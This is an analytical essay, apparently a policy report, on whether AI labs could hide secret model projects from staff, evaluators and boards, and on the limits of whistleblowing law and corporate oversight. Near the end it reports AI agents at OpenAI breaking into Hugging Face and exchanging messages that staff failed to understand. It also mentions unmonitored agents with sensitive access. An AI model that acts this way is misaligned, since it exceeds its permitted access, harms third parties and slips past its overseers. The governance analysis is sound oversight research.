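Staff moves are visible to more people than any scheduling log is. Colleagues notice empty desks and declined meetings, and personnel records show who has changed managers. How much colleagues notice depends on who moves. Thirty people are 1.5% of a lab with 2,000 employees, and at a growing company that many may change teams in an ordinary month. But if the lab has only 40 specialists in large training runs and ten of them stop coming to the weekly meeting, the other 30 will probably guess that something big is being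 trained, though very little beyond that.

Requests for evaluations, which test what a model can do, may be the most informative trace. A request usually identifies the model version and the ability to be tested. A tester asked to check an unfamiliar model for skill at designing viruses therefore learns that the model exists and that someone is worried it has that skill.

A project can easily avoid leaving this trace, however, because its own members can run the tests or skip them. If they skip them, the leaders will know less about their own model. Outside evaluators depend on what the company tells them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research skills. METR sent the company more than two dozen questions about the report and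 got answers, but an evaluator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists.

### Strong models that need less computing

A secret project may not need a training run as large as 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses and that many recent gains came from better methods, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

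Anthropic had similarly said in early 2025 that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26-operation model, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). This fits the arithmetic above, since $30 million would pay for about 2 × 10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour.

The statement matters for detection because a smaller run leaves smaller traces of its computing. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. A 10^25 run needs only 10,000 chips for 29 days and costs about $14 million. In a fleet of a million chips, it uses 1% of the month's capacity and 0.08% of the year's chip time.

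In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the news really bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. One person replied that covert projects must be easier than the planners had assumed. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less sure, noting that Anthropic's claim covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. He guessed that one of these, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods have made training about three times as efficient, so a secret model of the same strength would still need about 10^26.

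Nesov's figures are guesses, but he has identified the main question in the dispute, which is how much computing the dangerous abilities require. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing a computing figure for each model. Labs usually keep these figures from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that releasing even the general statement had a competitive downside.

Also on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* of how well the company's models predict text, going back to 2023. Its last three points represent unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), points out that the November model scored well above the best one on sale. Anthropic's own staff presumably knew about all three, so this was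 not a secret project in the sense meant here. But the public learned of them because the company chose to release the chart, and estimates of the size of its fleet could not have revealed them.

### Three kinds of secret project

A company can conceal something important by secretly training a new model, secretly giving a known model further training, or using a known model for a purpose it doesn't disclose. The table compares these three cases in a fleet of a million chips. The size of the further training and the number of chips per agent are invented.

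| Secret project | Chips used for 29 days | Share of the month's capacity | Share of the year's chip time | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 10% | 0.8% | $139 million |
| Further training of a known model, 5 × 10^24 operations | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.04% | $7 million |
| Undisclosed use of a known model by 1,500 AI agents, one chip each | 1,500 | 0.15% | 0.01% | $2 million |

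Training a new model in secret leaves every trace described so far, including the preparatory experiments, and only the evaluation requests are easy to avoid. The team would have to explain away chips that were missing for a month to the engineers who run the scheduler, and perhaps the absence of several specialists to their colleagues.

Training an existing model further leaves fewer traces than training a new one, because the model's name is already familiar, its code exists, and a handful of people may be enough. Labs also do this all the time. Nesov infers from the published charts that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep adding to the initial training of models they have already built. A 5,000-chip job under a known model's name would therefore look routine, even if its purpose was to teach the model something the safety staff had never tested. The traces most likely to help are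 the data the project used and a saved model that doesn't match the version the company evaluated.

Measures designed for new models can miss this kind of project. The chart Kaplan published shows pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning, which comes later, doesn't affect this measure. If a company secretly gave a model months of reinforcement learning in hacking, the model's point on the chart would not move.

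Further training can also be large, however. The reinforcement learning run that OpenAI put on hold in August 2026 was the largest it had planned, and a secret run on that scale might be almost as visible as a new model.

Undisclosed use is the hardest of the three to find from computing records, because no training takes place. At one chip per agent, which is probably too many since a chip can usually serve several at once, the 1,500 agents would need 1,500 chips. If AI-driven research takes 12% of the research computing in this fleet, it occupies about 80,000 chips, and the agents would add less than 2% to that. A building full of chips running secret agents would also look the same as one that serves customers.

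This kind of project does leave a usage log, which records who gave the model which instructions and what it did next. A reviewer who read the right part of the log might understand the project within minutes. Forethought fears that an executive could obtain access without logging, which would be serious because this kind of project may leave no other record worth searching.

### When a record exists but nobody acts on it

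Most of these records exist for some other purpose. Engineers use scheduling logs to keep chips busy and finance staff use cost reports to control spending, but neither group is looking for secret projects. Work inside a lab can also go unwatched without anyone meaning to hide it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

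Assigning someone to look for these traces would help, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose one in 1,000 large jobs belongs to an improper secret project, and a check of the scheduling log flags 90% of improper jobs and 5% of legitimate ones. The reviewer would investigate about 55 legitimate jobs for every improper one, and might well give up before reaching the improper one.

Combining traces makes flags more reliable. If a check of spending is equally accurate and its errors are independent, about 24% of the jobs that both checks flag are improper. With a third such check, perhaps of data purchases, about 85% of the jobs that all three flag are improper.

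In practice, false alarms would not be independent, because a legitimate flagship model also uses many chips and a lot of money and would set off all three alarms. A reviewer could dismiss such an alarm quickly only if she could find out who had approved the project and which overseers knew about it.

Compartments make the traces harder to combine because engineers see the chips, finance staff see the money, and procurement staff see the data. If none of them may ask the others what a codename refers to, each has only a flag that is wrong more than 98% of the time. Anthropic has said it plans to give outside evaluators embedded at the company access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Whether they could find a secret project would depend on whether their access included the logs and purchase records of compartments they had not been told about.

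## Whether staff could notice a hidden project and report it

To expose a hidden project, an employee has to notice it, understand what she has noticed, have evidence, have a lawful way to report it and find someone who believes her. Compartments make all five steps harder, even if nobody set them up for that purpose.

### Noticing, understanding and proving it

Noticing a hidden project is probably the easiest step if the project is large, since a month-long job on 100,000 chips is hard to overlook. A project that only uses a known model for an undisclosed purpose might go unnoticed by everyone outside it.

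Understanding that a project is hidden is harder, because it requires knowing that the people who should have been told about it weren't. Suppose a sealed team trains a model to break into computer systems and its leaders never tell the safety staff. A researcher on the team knows what the model can do, but she can't see who else has access and may assume that the safety staff do. A safety tester hasn't been sent the model and doesn't know it exists. What each of them knows isn't alarming on its own.

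Outside advice can help a little. AIWI, a nonprofit founded in Berlin to support AI whistleblowers, runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). An expert could tell a researcher whether a test result is worrying, but not whether her company's safety staff have seen it.

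An employee can lose her job for gathering proof. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes improper system access, bypassing access controls and removing internal information as misconduct. Someone outside a compartment therefore breaks the rules if she opens its files to check a suspicion. Someone inside may read the files, but taking documents out of OpenAI's systems counts as theft unless the law protects it. Both can still describe what they saw in their ordinary work and tell an investigator which log or folder to open, though naming a log or folder helps only if the investigator can open it.

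### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI revised its whistleblowing policy in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes. Staff at both companies also have legal protections under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and under the state's older labor law, which covers employees in every industry.

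| Channel | Who may use it | What they need | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Employees and contractors | A good-faith concern | A manager, the compliance team, an anonymous line or an outside authority |
| Anthropic's policy | Employees, directors and apparently research partners | A suspicion that Anthropic has broken its safety framework | The executive in charge of the framework, or the president if the report is about that executive |
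| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similarly responsible colleague with authority to investigate |
| California's general law | Any employee | Reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |

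None of these channels requires people to belong to a compartment to report on it. But they may not know enough to make a report, and the recipient may not be able to check it.

OpenAI encourages staff to report even when they are unsure, but warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. A report from someone outside a compartment will often be vague. The compliance team reviews safety concerns with subject experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, and can pass the concerns to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI doesn't consider this process a formal investigation.

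The policy does not give the compliance team a right of access to every compartment. If a project's leaders have to give access to the person investigating a complaint, they learn that someone has complained. The experts who know most about a restricted project are likely to be working on it.

AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, but found no way to appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

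Anthropic's reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework, so it would not cover a hidden project that broke none of the framework's commitments. (Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote.) At that time, reports went to Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer. He probably knows about most compartmentalized research, which would help him judge a report, but he may also have approved the project being reported.

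Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. xAI had a private one, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

Employees have reason to be wary of internal channels. According to AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported internally first, as did 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two percentages describe different groups, so they can't reliably show how much starting internally raises the risk of retaliation, although a direct comparison would suggest about sixfold. Some difference is also to be expected, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

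### What the law protects

SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be that a model will contribute, in a single incident and in one of a few listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this test could deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new AI risk is hard to calculate. An engineer who has noticed only that 100,000 chips are busy may have good reason to suspect a secret project but little reason to suspect that it could cause harm on that scale.

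An employee is better placed to report a hidden project if she can point to a violation. For example, SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee may report a breach of that rule to the authorities.

Staff would most likely uncover a hidden project by comparing notes. But SB 53 protects what an employee tells a colleague only if that colleague has authority over her or, like her, is responsible for safety risks and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It usually wouldn't protect two engineers from different compartments who discuss their suspicions with each other.

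Large developers must also give these safety employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A report that accuses an officer of wrongdoing is not shared with that officer. But an employee outside the compartment may not know who approved the project, and a report that accuses nobody goes to every officer, including the one responsible.

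Anonymity is weaker in a small compartment, because a report containing a fact that only ten people know narrows the possible senders to those ten. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

An employee's one real advantage in a retaliation suit is the burden of proof. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. The state's fine of up to $10,000 per violation would not deter a company with billions in revenue. Contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, get none of this protection.

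SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a contract might override the protection of an employee on a sealed government project. Even if her report reaches the attorney general, the Institute for Law & AI sees no clear mandate for that office to intervene unless someone has broken a law.

Federal law adds little that is specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, August 2026) still urged lawmakers to expand the pending proposals. Existing financial law could help an employee who believes her company has misled investors about a secret project. But AIWI notes that the Supreme Court has limited one of the main protections,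 under the Dodd-Frank Act, to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which excludes those who told only their employer.

European law is better suited than SB 53 to exposing hidden projects. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, European law can protect people who go public about a breach of EU law if they reasonably believe that reporting it to the authorities would lead to retaliation or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence. SB 53 does not explicitly protect people who go public, even in an emergency.

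### What happened to staff who spoke up

Several AI lab employees have raised concerns, with mixed results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later forecast that a company would build AGI in secret, left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

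A month later, OpenAI insiders objected that their agreements seemed to require them to get the company's permission before taking concerns to regulators. One of them told the Washington Post that the contracts discouraged "talking to federal regulators", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports. OpenAI said it had never barred such reports. It published its whistleblowing policy that October, so the publicity may well have led to a change within months.

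Internal warnings have sometimes been slow to bring change. OpenAI employees reportedly began warning executives and the board about weak security before late 2022, but the company's security sprints came in 2026.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated to the firing. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, though they admit that almost nobody could prove retaliation. One of them, Karl Koch, founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger protections. The public facts don't establish why OpenAI fired her, but colleagues who suspect retaliation may keep quiet even if they are wrong.

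Even a resignation can have political effects. Semafor's sources said that in September 2026 three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill that was largely a response to an Anthropic researcher's resignation (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Most of these employees complained about things many of their colleagues could see, such as contracts, a product or shared code. None of them is publicly known to have exposed a sealed project. That may be because the labs had nothing improper to expose, or because compartmentalization kept it hidden.

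### Trade secrets under cover of whistleblowing

Executives worry that employees could leak trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* considers that fear justified. The Information reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against whistleblower protection bills, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, openly support SB 53.

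Compartmentalization makes this conflict worse because a project's existence can be a secret. An employee can complain about a bad product launch without revealing anything valuable, but a complaint about a secret project reveals at least that the project exists.

The risk of exposing secrets depends on who receives the report. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and the attorney general's annual summary must leave out trade secrets. A thief could still steal a report from a government office, but reporting there exposes much less than a newspaper story would. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, citing national security, but exempts disclosures that the law protects.

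An employee may not know whether SB 53 would protect her if she reported a concern. Protection depends on whether she had reasonable cause for her belief, and a court might decide that only after she has spoken. The less she can see from inside her compartment, the greater the risk that she reveals a real secret and turns out to have no protection.

Closing internal channels for raising concerns might not prevent leaks either. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that they usually go to the press only after trying to raise their concerns at work.

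### Being believed

An employee with direct knowledge of a problem can report it for years without persuading anyone. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) recounts how Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic tests, and they ignored him. Whitehurst understood the science and worked in the laboratory, advantages that an AI engineer outside a compartment wouldn't have.

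The public has also heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that a warning about a dangerous secret model could sound like more hype. Officials also have good reason to doubt even sincere witnesses, because those who described KONA BLUE as an existing government compartment seem to have been sincere but were wrong. If an engineer reported a secret project, the company could truthfully reply that she never worked on it. Documents or a second witness would make her more credible, but compartments make both hard to find.

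### How long a secret would hold

If N people know about a project, and each discloses it with probability p in a year regardless of what the others do, the chance of at least one disclosure within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Assuming each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance per year of disclosing it, the chance of a disclosure within six months is about 5% for 10 people, 22% for 50 and 99% for 1,000. The chance reaches 50% after almost seven years for 10 people, 17 months for 50 and 25 days for 1,000. A project that needs only a few months of secrecy could therefore succeed even if the public eventually learns everything.

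The 1% is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. Grimes built a similar model to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, the US internet surveillance programme Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's forensic failures. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, then calculated the p that would give a 50% chance of exposure by then.

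The table puts his highest and lowest estimates into the formula above, over six months.

| People who know | Assumed p of 1% | FBI forensics, p of 0.0245% | PRISM, p of 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 12% | 0.2% |

Grimes deliberately kept his estimates of p low by using large headcounts. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, though he thought far fewer would have known about the programme. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the microscopic hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises p to about 0.4%, not far from the assumed 1%.

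Grimes's estimate of p could instead be too high because he used only secrets that came out, as Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* Including secrets that are still being kept would lower the average, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias and thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but neither bias can be measured, so we can't determine what p would be at an AI lab from three very different scandals.

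Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three men who exposed these scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked in or for the same institutions and found out about it. Access lists exist to keep such people from finding out, so a compartmentalized team could be less likely to be exposed than an open office where the same number of people know the secret.

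Critics also complained of a basic mathematical error at the start of Grimes's paper, according to Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math*. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* (2016) and wrote that his conclusions still held.

The corrected formula still caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people know. For 1,000 people over six months at a p of 1%, it gives a 39% chance of a leak, where the simpler formula gives 99%. It would also give a million careless people a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year. Grimes used the same leak rate again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The two formulas differ little for teams of 10 or 50, the sizes that matter most for a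 sealed project.

Both formulas treat people as independent, but employees of one company share its contracts and culture, and they see what happens to colleagues who speak up. Suppose p is 2% at half of all labs and zero at the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people at a randomly chosen lab discloses a secret within six months is only 50%. p also includes accidental disclosures, which have little to do with conscience. For example, Anthropic's drafts about Claude Mythos became public because someone left them in an open folder.

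Grimes also assumes that any leak ends a secret, but Whitehurst's letters were ignored. For a hidden AI project, p should be the chance that a person completes all five steps, including being believed. If a compartment halved the chance of success at each step, p would fall by a factor of 32, and the 22% for 50 people would drop below 1%. Cutting the team from 50 people to 10, perhaps by giving most of the work to AI, would only reduce the 22% to 5%.

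## What a board of directors can be kept from knowing

An employee who can't persuade her managers may hope to reach the board of directors, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But most directors don't work at the company, so they depend on others for information, usually the executives they are supposed to supervise.

### How information reaches a board

Executives and their staff prepare the papers for a board meeting, and a few managers present them. Directors can ask about anything, but they mostly ask about what is in the papers. Nearly all of them have other jobs. Suppose a director gives the company 250 hours a year. A lab with 2,000 employees does about four million hours of work a year, so most of what she learns is a summary of someone else's summary. She might read that a model's hacking skills are below the company's danger threshold. To judge whether that is right,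 she would have to know how the testers prompted the model and how long they let it try, and few directors have the background to make that judgment.

Directors also pick things up informally, from an old colleague or an employee they meet in a corridor. Executives control this route much less.

A compartment can keep information out of both the board's papers and directors' informal conversations with staff. Suppose a lab trains a model in a sealed project without telling its safety staff. The safety staff then write the board an honest paper about the company's models that leaves out the most dangerous one. Only an executive who reads the draft and knows about the project can see what is missing. An engineer from the project who meets a director in the corridor may think she isn't allowed to mention the model, because the director isn't on the access list.

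The law mostly favors the director. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law entitles directors to examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. A chief executive would have trouble refusing a request on the grounds that the director wasn't in the compartment. But the director has to know what to ask for, and she may never have heard of the project.

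### What OpenAI's board learned late

The best-documented dispute over what an AI lab told its board concerns OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company. Helen Toner, who was a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no warning and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024).

She repeated this under oath in 2026, in a deposition played at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*, she said she was used to the board not being informed about things. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified about the launch. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that chief executive Sam Altman had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT.

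Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the events in dispute, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought to warn the directors, but it doesn't contradict Toner. The episode is also limited evidence about secrecy, because it involved a public product launch rather than a hidden capability.

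Toner's more serious claim is that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. One of these processes was the review of new models before release by an internal deployment safety board. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman told directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner asked for proof and found it had approved only one.

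Hagey also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward. If the account is right, the directors learned informally what they should have been told in the meeting. In a sealed project, far fewer employees would have known enough to tell them.

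Another disputed approval involved Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. TechYes reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

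Altman allegedly made that statement to Murati, not to the board. The directors learned of it from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who included Murati's screenshots in a memo. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he could confirm little of it. He hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

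### The dismissal and the dispute over it

Sutskever wrote the 52-page memo because the independent directors had asked him for evidence. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Sutskever didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear." He used a disappearing email because he worried the memo might leak. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

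On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

The directors' own secrecy weakened their case. They were keeping the inquiry from Altman, so they couldn't ask him to answer the accusations, and they couldn't question many other executives without risking that he would find out. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Afterwards the directors gave the public so few reasons that, as Fortune put it, Altman appeared to have been wronged by "a bunch of clumsy amateurs."

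The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not a full report. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. These findings are compatible with Toner's claim that the directors couldn't believe what Altman told them, but they don't settle whether the directors were right.

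Altman denies that he was dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticized how the directors had handled his removal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

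The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle who told the board what.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The board had no notice of ChatGPT's launch | Toner's and McCauley's testimony | Whether anyone thought the launch important enough to mention |
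| Altman misdescribed safety approvals to the board | Toner's account and Hagey's reporting | Whether he did, and if so whether he meant to |
| Altman misstated legal advice to Murati | Murati's testimony | Whether it was a lie or a misunderstanding |
| Altman showed a pattern of lying | Sutskever's memo, a court exhibit | How much of the memo is true, since much of it was secondhand |

All the main witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, Altman was defending his job, and Musk owned a competing AI company. Still, people who held different positions at OpenAI described similar problems. McCauley testified about growing doubts over whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the business as the stakes for AI safety were rising (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

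OpenAI's directors allegedly did not know things that many employees knew, but nobody in these disputes has shown that the company compartmentalized information to keep it from the board.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

Directors have a legal duty to try to stay informed. It comes largely from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings them the information they need. Under a later ruling, directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. The Caremark court warned that a claim that directors breached this duty might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

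*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that suing directors for failing to monitor a risk wasn't hopeless. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee and didn't require managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it followed government food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed anyway, because the directors themselves had to try to monitor a risk so central to the business.

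A 2021 ruling about Boeing is even closer to the situation at an AI lab. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue the directors. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and heard about safety mainly when management chose to raise it. The court did not accept these occasional reports as a substitute for a system for monitoring safety.

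Officers have a similar duty to gather information about serious problems in their own area and report it upward. In 2023 the Court of Chancery applied this duty to the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. At an AI lab, a head of research would be responsible for research, and a chief executive for the whole company.

### Whether a secret training project would count

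If food safety is central to a company that makes only ice cream, the dangers of AI models are probably central to a company that makes little besides AI models. A lab's board with no system for hearing about those dangers would be in a weak position. But no court has yet applied Caremark to a secret training project, and there are two obstacles to doing so.

Successful claims against directors for failures of oversight have mostly involved broken laws or safety rules. In 2009 the Court of Chancery declined to hold Citigroup's directors responsible for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring misconduct. Training a model without telling the board is not in itself a crime. But if a hidden model made a lab's public statements about catastrophic risk materially false, the lab would be breaking California's SB 53, and a claim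 against its directors would be easier.

The other obstacle is that directors only have to try to stay informed. Suppose a board has a safety committee that receives regular reports, and the chief executive leaves one project out of them. The directors have probably done their duty, and Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. The executive may have breached her own duty by hiding the project. The directors would be in more trouble if an employee had written to them about it and they had deliberately done nothing.

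Shareholders usually bring these lawsuits after some harm has become public, so the law does little about a secret that is never exposed. But it gives directors a reason to ask, at every meeting, whether the company is training or using any significant model that is not in their board papers, and to record the answer. Asking takes almost no time. An executive who wants to hide a project then has to lie to the board instead of just not mentioning it, though some executives will lie, as the Theranos fraud shows.

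### What OpenAI's safety committee can ask to see

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit now controls the company that builds the models, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises about who oversees safety in return for not opposing the change.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee's chair may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. He receives everything regularly shared with the company's board, plus any other safety and security information the board gets. The Delaware Department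 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rights.

These rights would have helped in a dispute like the one in 2023, when a few directors knew things that others didn't. But they entitle the chair only to what the company's board receives, so if executives keep a project from that board, this provision gives the chair no right to information about it.

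Another provision, which could reach further, requires the company to give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, AI models and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The provision isn't limited to released models, so the nonprofit could apparently demand to test an unreleased one. But it would have to know that the model existed, and the agreement may protect the value of the company's intellectual property.

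According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published by campaigners in October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit's board demanded information from the company's board, most of the directors making the demand would also receive it.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticized the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. But Kolter was describing models on their way to release, and a model that OpenAI meant to use only internally might never come up for such a review.

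The group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether starting a secret training run would need the committee's approval.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested what reaches the committee. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but didn't understand the significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Executives couldn't have told the committee about the models' role during that week, but they could have told it about the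 earlier failures. As of September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had. Investigators may find out, because Delaware's Department of Justice has subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

In September the committee gained a member who can question technical claims, the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An expert like him is more likely to notice when a test result makes no sense, or when the researchers presenting it seem to be comparing it with a model he hasn't heard of.

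### Anthropic's board and its trust

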